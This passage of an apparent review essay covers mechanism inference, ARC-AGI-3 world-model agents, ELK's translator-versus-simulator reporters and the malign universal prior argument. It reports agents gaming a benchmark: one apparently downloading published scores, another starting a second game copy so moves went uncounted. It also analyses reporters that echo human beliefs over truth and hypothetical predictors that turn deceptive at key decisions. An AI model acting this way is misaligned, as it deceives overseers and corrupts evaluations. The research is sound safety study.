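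His main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Mendel crossed hybrid plants that had round yellow peas with each other and found round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's laws of inheritance explain this ratio, but so do two independent tosses of a biased coin, one for shape and one for colour, each with a three-quarters chance of the dominant trait. If a hybrid is instead crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's laws predict equal numbers of all four types, while the coin tosses still predict 9:3:3:1.

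McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated crosses between hybrids, then tested them on the cross with a wrinkled green plant. Even networks that predicted the original data almost equally well gave different probabilities for the new cross, with an average spread of 0.095. The spread fell to 0.029 when the training data included labelled crosses of the new kind.

Language models add a further danger that McCormick calls *narrative collapse*. They can turn a large set of possible mechanisms into one fluent story, which readers then take as established. DeepSeek-R1's account of the product choices shows how easily this might happen. It was clear and plausible, and it fitted better than three published strategies, but its strict tie-breaking rule was wrong. Binz and colleagues found the mistake only by comparing the account with Centaur, and Centaur could not have helped them choose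 between two accounts that predict the same choices.

McCormick treats a preference for simplicity as another assumption. He asks researchers who rely on it to state how they measure simplicity, which alternatives remain possible and what evidence would count against their choice. By this standard, measuring simplicity by the number of units, by a Halstead score or by a psychologist's sense of what is understandable involves three different assumptions, which may lead to different mechanisms from the same data.

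### Evidence that could separate them

An experimenter who knows two rival hypotheses can sometimes tell them apart by concentrating on problems where their predictions differ most. For example, a person might blend the two strategies on every problem, or use take-the-best on half the problems and equal weighting on the rest. In the example where the best expert likes A and the two worst like B, with β = 5, an even blend gives A a probability of 28%, while switching between the strategies gives it 48%.

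Other accounts require evidence besides choices. For example, an animal might remember a separate value for each of two options, or it might remember their sum and difference. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so both memories can produce the same behaviour. Tiny networks can show that two quantities are enough, but not which two the brain stores.

Interventions on neurons might show whether the programs describe how the brain works. Kasenberg and colleagues propose looking for brain activity that tracks the new quantities in their programs, then disturbing particular regions. If monkeys record novelty separately from reward, some disturbance should reduce their interest in new pictures without affecting how they learn from rewards. The researchers describe their programs as candidate hypotheses until such tests succeed.

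Comparisons with brain recordings have been encouraging. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce behaviour in a cognitive task, including its characteristic errors. The networks' internal activity matched qualitative features that other researchers had reported in macaque brains. Centaur's internal activity also predicts human brain scans better than the original Llama's does. But as with the linear probes of the orbit networks, such a match doesn't show that the network works like a brain.

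Transfer to new tasks is another test, since a rule that reflects the real mechanism should still predict well when the task changes but the mechanism doesn't. The black box has sometimes transferred better than the readable model. When Binz and colleagues moved from tasks with two options to one with three, Centaur gave people's choices an average probability of 66%, while the specialised model gave them 38%, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Successful transfer therefore doesn't show that a model is mechanistic, though the specialised model's failure is evidence against it, at least with the parameters it had learned on the earlier tasks.

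The discovered programs differ considerably between species and tasks that psychologists had usually described with similar models. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the brain may use different algorithms for these tasks. The search may instead have found different descriptions of one underlying process. Testing the same animals on several of the tasks would help decide between these explanations, because a single process would have to account for all their choices.

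## Unfamiliar games: world models written as programs

The player of an unfamiliar computer game can experiment with every move, at least on the parts of the game that the controls affect, whereas researchers who study monkeys or people can seldom change one part of the mind and observe the effect. Several groups have used such games to test whether language models can find hidden rules. Their systems often write the world model, an account of the game's states and how they change, as a program that people can read, run and edit.

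### Games without instructions

The best-known test is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of 135 games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones build on what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

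The designers used program length to check that the games differ. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution had 1,000 lines, for example, a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer would mean the games were too alike. The test is a rough measure of algorithmic mutual information.

The score depends on the number of moves, because François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each level that the agent completes, the score is

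(human moves / agent moves)²,

with a cap slightly above 1 for agents that need fewer moves than people. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level. If people need 10 moves, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes only the first three of six levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. An agent can't afford to try everything, and has to choose experiments that are worth their cost.

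### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration and runs its official tests on harder, private ones. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Date of score | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
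|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.10% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.40% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reported the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the adapted November scores in *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard November scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

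Memory seems to explain much of the difference between the setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A low score in the standard setup may therefore mean that a model inferred the rules but did not retain them.

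With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels. The human figure is hard to beat, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Rules as code

After the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how models failed, using 160 records of games and the reasoning behind the moves. Some models noticed what a move did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for a familiar one. Others finished an early level without learning anything that helped with the next. A written set of rules that the agent can test might prevent such errors.

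Researchers wrote world models as programs before these games existed. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes Python functions for how the state changes and when the player earns a reward, and these functions must agree with past experience. The method also favours programs in which some plan leads to a reward, so that trying the plan either succeeds or exposes an error in the program. PoE-World (2025) combines several small programs into one probabilistic prediction. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that these methods typically start with a ready-made description of the state. ARC-AGI-3 supplies only coloured cells, so the agent must also decide what the objects are.

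Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, adapted the approach to the new games in May 2026. The agent is Codex, an OpenAI system in which a language model can edit files and run code. It works in a loop:

1. Make some moves, and record the screen after each one.
2. Write a program that turns the screen into objects and calculates how each move changes them.
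3. Replay all the recorded moves in the program, and list every screen that it predicts wrongly.
4. Repair the program until the mismatches disappear.
5. Simplify it by replacing special cases with general rules, and replay the moves again.
6. Search inside the program for a series of moves that wins the level, then play them in the real game. If a screen differs from the prediction, stop and return to step 4.

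Moves inside the program are free, so the agent can try thousands of plans before it commits to one.

Step 3, *replay verification*, requires every cell on the screen to match. A program could still pass by storing the recorded screens and playing them back, just as a network could memorise its table of sums, so the instructions forbid the agent to load recorded screens into the rules. Step 5 stands in for MDL, but the system doesn't measure the program's length.

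On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and completed 15 games. With GPT-5.4 it scored 41.29% and completed eight. Rodionov found that agents sometimes looked for shortcuts. In earlier tests, one agent apparently downloaded a record of published scores or similar material for its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

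### A rule that failed on level 3

Schema, Zeng and colleagues' agent, uses a similar loop. Its record of the game LS20 shows how a program can fit every move so far and still be wrong. In LS20, the player carries a symbol to a goal, and the symbol must match the goal. On level 3, the agent's program correctly reproduced the first 138 recorded moves. It predicted that the symbol would stay orange on move 139, but the symbol turned blue because the level contained a new device that changes colours. The agent added this effect to the program, which then reproduced all 139 moves. A search through 795 simulated states found a 15-move solution.

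For the first 138 moves, the rules "the colour never changes" and "the colour changes at a certain device" made the same predictions. Similarly, a program that continues the pattern 010101... forever and one that stops it at step 1000 agree until that step. A preference for short programs favours "the colour never changes", which was wrong.

The mistake did little harm because the agent compared every screen with its prediction. On level 2 of the same game, Zeng and colleagues tested a version without this check. This version assumed that the player could refuel at the same station repeatedly, and it committed to a plan of 43 moves. On the first move, the used station disappeared, contrary to the program's prediction, but the agent played the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy.

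Repairing a program can also break rules that used to work, which is why the agent replays the whole history. In another game, AR25, a version of Schema without replay changed how its program identified the selected piece. The change solved a problem on level 3, but on a set of 16 moves from level 1, the number the program predicted correctly fell from 16 to 1.

### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov's first agent combined programs, replay and simplification, so its results could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions in July:

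- The text-only version keeps a written description of the rules. It can still run short pieces of code when it wants to.
- The program version must also maintain a program of the game and a planner, in whatever form it likes.
- The simplification version adds prompts to simplify the program each time the agent pauses, usually after it completes or fails a level.
- The verification version also has to reproduce the recorded screens exactly. It receives templates for the program and tools that check it.

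Each version played the 25 public games once in each of four settings (two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort). The table gives the average score in per cent, with the number of unfinished levels (out of 183) in brackets.

| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
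| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The choice of model and effort affected the score most. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% in the weakest setting to 73% in the strongest, while the best and worst versions within a setting differed by only 5 to 14 points. Requiring a program did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort. A capable model can apparently keep track of these games in prose and write code only when needed.

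The simplification prompts raised the score in three of the four settings, with the largest gain from 44.72 to 53.10. In the weakest setting, they lowered it from 33.54 to 30.60. Rodionov had anticipated that repeated rewriting could damage a model that is only partly right. However, the agent left fewer levels unfinished with the prompts in every setting, including the weakest, so the evidence of harm is weak.

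The evidence of benefit is not strong either, because each version played each game only once per setting. In the setting with the largest gain, Rodionov's scores on individual games range from 90 points higher with simplification to 85 points lower, and the average gain of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 7.5. One unlucky game can lower the average by more than the smallest gain, 3.4 points. The verification version with GPT-5.5 scored 4.76% on one game where it had scored 86% with less effort, and that drop alone lowered its average by more than 3 points.

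Verification scored highest in every setting, though sometimes by less than a point over simplification. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text-only version. It also changed several things at once, so the fixed templates may account for some of the improvement that seems to come from replay.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of the text-only and verification agents with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97% and finished every level, while the text-only agent scored 92.34% and left five levels unfinished. At maximum effort, both finished every level, and the verification agent scored 98.77% to the text-only agent's 95.97%. The text-only agent used 41% fewer moves than the human total and less than a third as many tokens as the verification agent. For this model and these games, a persistent program helped but was not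 necessary.

### What the simplification prompts show

These results are modestly positive, but they do not directly test a simplicity prior. The prompts ask the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence does not require and to replace special cases with shared rules. Unlike a prior, they leave the agent to decide what counts as simpler, and nothing weighs a shorter program against a worse fit.

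Under MDL, the agent would do this weighing, and the result would sometimes conflict with replay verification. Correcting one wrong cell on a predicted screen takes 12 bits for its position and 4 for its colour. A special rule that fixes one cell on each of three screens therefore saves about 48 bits, the length of six characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each. Almost any line of Python is longer, so under MDL the agent would not add the rule until the error had recurred many more times. Exact replay requires the agent to fix the error at once. Rodionov's agent may patch an occasional screen by hand, but its instructions describe such patches as a sign that the model is missing something.

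The comparison also doesn't test agents with a preference for simplicity against agents without one, because the program version's instructions already tell it to keep the code as simple as possible, and all four versions are reminded that the game is a simple visual puzzle. The simplification version adds repeated pressure to simplify, but it also uses between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many tokens as the program version. More reasoning effort raised every version's score, so some of the gain may come from re-examining the evidence.

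Some of the prompts include information about the games, such as "Assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation." This is good advice for games that people designed for others to solve in about 20 minutes, but it might be bad advice for modeling a cell or an economy. Success on these games would therefore show only that a preference for simple rules works for games with simple rules.

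Stronger models may already prefer simple rules without a prompt, so the weak effect on them does not show that simplicity is unimportant. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan involving two coloured mechanisms. When it could run code, it wrote a separate solver for each part of a maze game and a program that compared its predictions with the screen. This check resembles replay verification, but nobody had to impose it. Training on a great deal of human code and explanation could produce such habits, and an experiment that only adds prompts can't measure them.

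All the games in Rodionov's study are public, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agent, but a model could still recognise a game from its screen. Results on public games also sometimes transfer poorly. The ARC Prize Foundation paid researchers to build general tools using three public games, then tried the tools on the others. One set of tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

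Rodionov proposes two comparisons, not yet run, that would provide more evidence about simplicity. The first would give the simplification prompts to a text-only agent. The second would remove them from the verification agent, which would be especially informative because exact replay would protect a half-finished model from careless simplification.

### Choosing what to try

Whatever kind of program an agent prefers, it can judge programs only on the evidence it has collected. WorldCoder gathers evidence mainly by pursuing rewards, which may never bring the player near an unknown device. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extends WorldCoder with a record of what the agent is still unsure about. For every type of object, action and situation, the record counts the effects the agent has seen. The games are deterministic, so different effects in apparently identical situations suggest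 that the program is missing a distinction.

Suppose the player has pressed "right" ten times, moved six times and stayed put four times. The agent looks for a feature that separates the two outcomes, such as a wall to the player's right. It then scores its remaining uncertainty about each group as

1 − (count of the most common effect) / (number of observations + 1).

The undivided group would score 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. After the split, the six presses with no wall score 0.14 and the four against a wall score 0.20. Both scores fall further with each consistent observation. The agent can now use its moves on objects with higher scores.

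OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and completed 20 of them. Without its record of uncertainty, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the two versions reached different levels. The full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced system observed 449, but the programs accounted for nearly all the effects observed in each case (99.9% for the full system and 96.4% for the reduced one). The reduced system mostly lacked evidence, so a better way of choosing among programs would have helped little. Random experiments were a poor substitute for the record of uncertainty and often interfered with plans that were already good enough.

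OPINE-World also keeps notes in ordinary language beside its program, for suspicions too vague to run as code. In a test on five games, the agent needed more moves and more tokens per level without these notes. This fits Rodionov's finding that text can do much of what a program does, and suggests that an agent does worse if it commits to code too soon.

In Schema, the language model chooses the experiments. It can specify a situation that would test a doubtful rule and use a search program to find a way to reach it. Zeng and colleagues give an example from DiG-bench, a set of text games, in which the agent has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d the game accepts. After the game accepted "a", the agent guessed that accepted strings end in a. When the game rejected "ba", the agent guessed that they also start with a. The game then accepted "ac", which ruled out that guess,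 so the agent guessed that accepted strings contain more a's than b's. The results for "baa", "abba" and "cad" all fit this rule, and the agent then classified eight new strings correctly.

The twelve strings that the agent tried do not prove the rule, because they also fit a more complex one, that a string must contain at least one a and different numbers of a's and b's. The agent never tried a string such as "abb", which would separate the two rules, so it chose between them by simplicity. Two of the eight new strings in the test happened to contain one a and two b's. The game rejected both, as the simpler rule predicted, which ruled out the alternative.

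The overall results do not settle whether a formal record of uncertainty is better than the model's own judgement. Schema scored 86.1% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, somewhat more than OPINE-World with the same model, but the systems differ in many other ways. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested each version on the ten public games that take people the most moves:

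| Version of Schema, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replay verification | 62.3% |
| Without planning tools | 59.2% |
| With prose in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks on each move | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points, which seems to contradict Rodionov's result for GPT-5.5. The harder games and the different model may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Schema stops a plan at the first wrong prediction, which requires a running program. Rodionov's July agents did not have to stop at wrong predictions, and doing so was the most valuable part of Schema.

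### Tests beyond the recorded moves

Replay shows that a program fits the moves an agent has already made. Finishing a level adds some evidence, but an agent can finish even if its program has a wrong rule for a device it never needed. With these games, researchers could compare the agent's program with the game's source code, which is impossible with a monkey or an economy.

In another test, Courtis and colleagues altered one game in three ways and measured how much of the program the agent had to rewrite. They compared programs that kept all the rules in one block, programs that had to divide them strictly by type of object, and programs that divided them only where the record of uncertainty supported this. When one existing mechanic changed, the last kind needed the fewest edits, as one would expect if parts of the program correspond to parts of the game. This advantage largely disappeared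 when new objects brought several new rules at once. The strictly divided programs predicted unseen moves worst because many effects depend on several objects together, so an imposed structure can put the boundaries between mechanisms in the wrong places.

A rule learned in one place can also work in another. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Schema with GPT-6 Astra learned around move 2,600 that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 moves later, the agent entered an unfamiliar room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program, left the rules unchanged and found a route of 38 moves. All 38 screens matched the program's predictions. Although Schema has no separate simplification step, its program grew to only about 2,000 lines over the first 20,000 moves, while a version that kept notes in prose accumulated more than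 6,000.

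## Asking a predictor what it knows

When an agent writes its world model as a program, people can read the objects and rules in it, but a neural network that predicts just as well has only parameters and internal activity to inspect. One way to find out what such a network has learned is to train a second network to answer questions about it. However, question-answering networks that work in very different ways can fit the same training data, and a preference for simplicity may select the wrong one.

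### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to ARC Prize), explores this problem through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system considers many series of actions and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people.

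A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the footage would look perfect. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to keep track of the fake. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. They look for a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks a fact and so improves the predictions, though they don't formally define knowledge.

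The second network, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train it only on cases that they understand well enough to supply the answers. Two reporters would get all of these right:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and converts them into human terms.
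- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a plan replaces the diamond with a fake that nobody could detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The two reporters are predictively equivalent on the training data, because people can't supply the right answer for a case that fools them. Any mistakes in people's answers favour the simulator, which reproduces them. A two-part code that uses the translator would have to list each mistake as an exception, which takes about 20 bits per mistake in a set of a million answers.

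Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of collecting harder cases, such as asking the person who planned a deception to supply the answers. A simulator of a better-informed person would fit those answers too, so what the learner ends up with still depends on its inductive bias.

### When translation takes more bits

A penalty on complexity might favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator needs a full model of how people reason, including how all their concepts relate to one another, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, that definition is very short.

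The definition gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, while the simulator's model of a person stays the same size. A predictor might represent the vault as solid objects, molecules, atoms or fields, and each makes "a person in the room" harder to define than the last.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells where simple rules decide whether each cell is alive or dead at the next step, based on its neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The inhabitants of this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain these counts as objects of various kinds, such as one that has size 5 and moves diagonally. The translator has to store the pattern of cells for each kind of object, while the simulator stores the inhabitants' rules for how objects behave.

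Suppose that the inhabitants recognise five kinds of object. Their rules take 100 bits for each kind, and their method of reasoning takes another 1,000. A pattern in a square n cells wide takes n² bits, unless it has regularities of its own. (These lengths are invented, and they leave out the code that both reporters need.)

| Width of each pattern | Translator, all five kinds | Translator, one kind only | Human simulator |
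|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 45 bits | 9 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 10 cells | 500 bits | 100 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 30 cells | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 1,500 bits |
| 100 cells | 50,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,500 bits |

A simplicity prior favours the translator by 1,000 bits when patterns are 10 cells wide, but favours the simulator by 3,000 bits when they are 30 cells wide. Training a separate reporter for each kind of object helps the translator, because the simulator needs the whole human model to answer even one question. However, this only raises the width at which the prior starts to favour the simulator from about 17 cells to about 39.

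The simulator could be even simpler in practice, because a predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people that the reporter might reuse. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because their counterexample works without it.

The counterexample shows that a complexity penalty can fail, but not how often. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. Whether the penalty works for a particular network depends on how that network represents ordinary things. A weighted sum was enough to read the board from the Othello networks, so the translation there was very short. Christiano and colleagues think translation may already be complicated for other networks.

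They also suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, which would favour the translator because it is specific to one predictor. If someone rearranged how the predictor represents the vault but left its forecast footage unchanged, the translator would produce gibberish, while the simulator would work as before. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the original predictor and outputting nonsense whenever it was given a different one. This takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, and a simple predictor can still be hard to translate. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, are very short, however large the patterns are.

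Another idea is to shorten the translator. A few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle, may be enough to single out one arrangement of particles. The translator could then store these facts and use a search to find the arrangement. Christiano and colleagues point out that the search must somehow exclude the human simulator, whose answers also agree with everything people believe about diamonds.

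### Penalising computation time

Description length does not measure how long a reporter takes to run, so Christiano and colleagues considered a penalty on computation time, similar to the speed prior. Even for a single question, the simulator has to make inferences from the footage using a person's whole model of the world, whereas the translator can often look up its answer because the predictor has already computed it.

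The advantage can disappear if the predictor is large enough, and the penalty then selects the simulator again. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, answering almost any question may mean reading many of them. In the Game of Life, recognising a pattern 100 cells wide means checking 10,000 cells, while the inhabitants' reasoning about coarse counts takes little longer than it did for small patterns.

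Harder training questions might slow the simulator down. Perfect reasoning about the real world is infeasible, since a reasoner shown footage of an encrypted message, for example, would have to break the code. But the translator may fail on such questions too, in which case the questions give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that some set of questions is slow for the simulator and quick for the translator, and they find this approach more promising than a penalty on complexity.

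A refinement also penalizes the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it uses. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

Unfortunately, this rewards a different shortcut: answering "yes" once it is clear either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it might still be stolen. A reporter using the shortcut answers "yes" at that point, and is wrong if the robber then steals the diamond.

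ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's state. A modified simulator can achieve this sensitivity by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If the original simulator was much shorter and faster than the translator, the modified version is too.

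### Reasoners inside short programs

The human simulator predicts by modeling a person's reasoning. Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior has a related problem, because some of its short programs may contain reasoners with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

Xu begins with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The rule doesn't apply to quoted text, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to use that one command and put the rest in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them. Likewise, the shortest program that predicts some data might take a detour through another universe. The argument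 has five premises:

1. The universal prior charges nothing for running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings discover that their universe has simple laws, and realise that a program which reads data from it will carry weight in the universal prior.
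4. They want to influence decisions that people elsewhere make with the universal prior, and they can control a place from which a short program might read.
5. They make the data at that place match what those people observe, until an important decision comes up, and then change it to suit themselves.

Xu estimates the length of such a program from the Game of Life. The rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. An 8-by-8-cell starting pattern takes 8 bytes, and an instruction to read a certain cell at certain times takes about 2. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody has shown that a pattern of 64 cells can lead to intelligent life, so the figure of 8 bytes for the starting pattern is a guess.

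The detour matters only if it is shorter than the direct route, which describes our universe and then specifies where in it the observer is. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) concludes that this depends on whether the other universe's laws take more bits to describe than the observer's location does. The beings have an advantage in locating the observer because they care only about places where somebody is making an important decision, which rules out the insides of stars and nearly everywhere else.

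Suppose our laws of physics take 1,000 bits to specify on either route, and locating a particular camera takes another 300 on the direct route, for a total of 1,300. The detour also needs 128 bits for the other universe and, say, 100 to single out one important decision among those that interest its inhabitants. Its total is 1,228 bits, which is 72 shorter. If locating the camera took only 200 bits, the direct route would be 28 bits shorter. All of these numbers except Xu's 128 are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, which also depend on the choice of universal computer.

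Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns deceptive need not be longer than one that stays honest. The program that repeated 01 and switched to zeros at step 1000 needed extra bits for the switch, but the program containing the beings has no instruction to switch. Its change follows from the beings' own plans, as do their accurate predictions.

Another objection is that the beings may have no control over what the shortest instruction reads, since it might read a cell from the first step, long before any life exists to influence it. Xu replies that the direct route faces the same difficulty, since it also has to start reading at some particular late moment. The necessary simulations might also take too many resources, or the beings might cancel out one another's influence if they want different things. Xu thinks a hundred equally influential civilisations could each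 try with 1% probability, which would give each a fair share of the influence.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument*, doubts that the beings could work out what to do. They live in a computable universe and can't run the universal prior, so they have to use a computable substitute. They then have to simulate a second universe that contains another such predictor, which runs many programs of its own. A reply beneath the post holds that understanding a predictor well enough to control it can take much less computation than running it. This is true of many algorithms, but it doesn't establish that it is true of this one.

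The bound on extra loss limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the direct program is 1,300 bits long and predicts perfectly, the mixture's total loss never exceeds 1,300 bits. A forecast that gives the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 loses about 10 bits, so the bound allows up to about 130 such errors. An honest mistake would add just as much loss, but the beings could choose to make their errors when a decision mattered most.

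*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* is sceptical that a penalty on running time is enough. The penalty seems to rule out programs that simulate whole universes, but a short, fast program could reason abstractly about who might be simulating the Earth without running the simulation itself.

Wyeth used to think that the argument for a malign universal prior would fail for Solomonoff induction, but he now finds it not obviously flawed. The prior includes no assumption that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting, so it may assign too low a probability to the observer's position. He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, since the other universe has to meet so many conditions and its hypothesis loses weight over time. The argument gives strong reason to think that the shortest hypothesis can differ from the most trustworthy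 one, but much weaker reason to think that they differ in the way it describes.

### Keeping the theories explicit

In both cases, the problem arises because nobody can read the hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*, which would keep its explanations separate from the machinery that answers questions. A world model generates theories to explain observations and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is, without storing anything between questions. Theories and questions are logical statements, written in ordinary or formal language, and can refer to unobserved things. The system is meant to have no lasting goals.

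One theory of the vault might have the diamond on its pedestal, and another might have a fake in its place. Suppose these are the only two theories, both predict the footage perfectly, and the second takes 5 more bits to state. A simplicity prior then favors the first by 32 to 1, so the inference machine would give a 97% probability that the diamond is there.

The answer is more informative than a plain "yes" because it leaves some probability for the fake. *AI and World Models* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid overconfidence in a single theory. But the 97% comes entirely from the prior. The paper suggests that the prior could also favour the known laws of physics, which would bring in evidence from outside the vault, but those laws are equally compatible with a real diamond and a fake one.

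Bengio and colleagues want the inference machine's answers to approximate a uniquely correct probability, which would leave the machine little freedom to shape them. But that probability is correct only relative to a prior. If the prior gave substantial weight to theories that contain manipulative reasoners, an accurate calculation would include those reasoners' influence.

Readable statements can also be ambiguous. In a theory, "the diamond is on its pedestal" could mean that the diamond is really there, or that a person watching would say it is. The two meanings agree whenever people are right, so training on such cases can't distinguish them. Choosing between these meanings is the same problem as choosing between the translator and the simulator.

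The proposal describes a design, and others have begun experiments on systems with a similar aim. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer, which infers programs from raw, text-free observations. A shared model of how the world changes runs these programs, and the system can recombine their basic operations to explain new observations. Baek and colleagues report that this helps it generalise. Because the system learns the basic operations itself, a person reading its theories would still have to work out what each operation stands for.

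## Whether agents that cope with change must learn causal models

We can find out what a system knows by training a second network to answer questions, or by watching what the system does when its surroundings change. A gardener who covers the plants whenever the heater fails presumably knows that the heater prevents frost. Two recent theorems make this kind of inference exact. They show that if an agent copes well enough with a wide enough range of situations, anyone who can query it about those situations can calculate a model of its environment from its choices.

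The idea that agents need a model of what they control is older than the proofs. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which is much weaker than the common reading that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it, since a controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem.

### Low regret under interventions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision after an intervention has changed its environment. The agent learns which intervention took place but has no practice in the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible decision rule minus that of its own rule.

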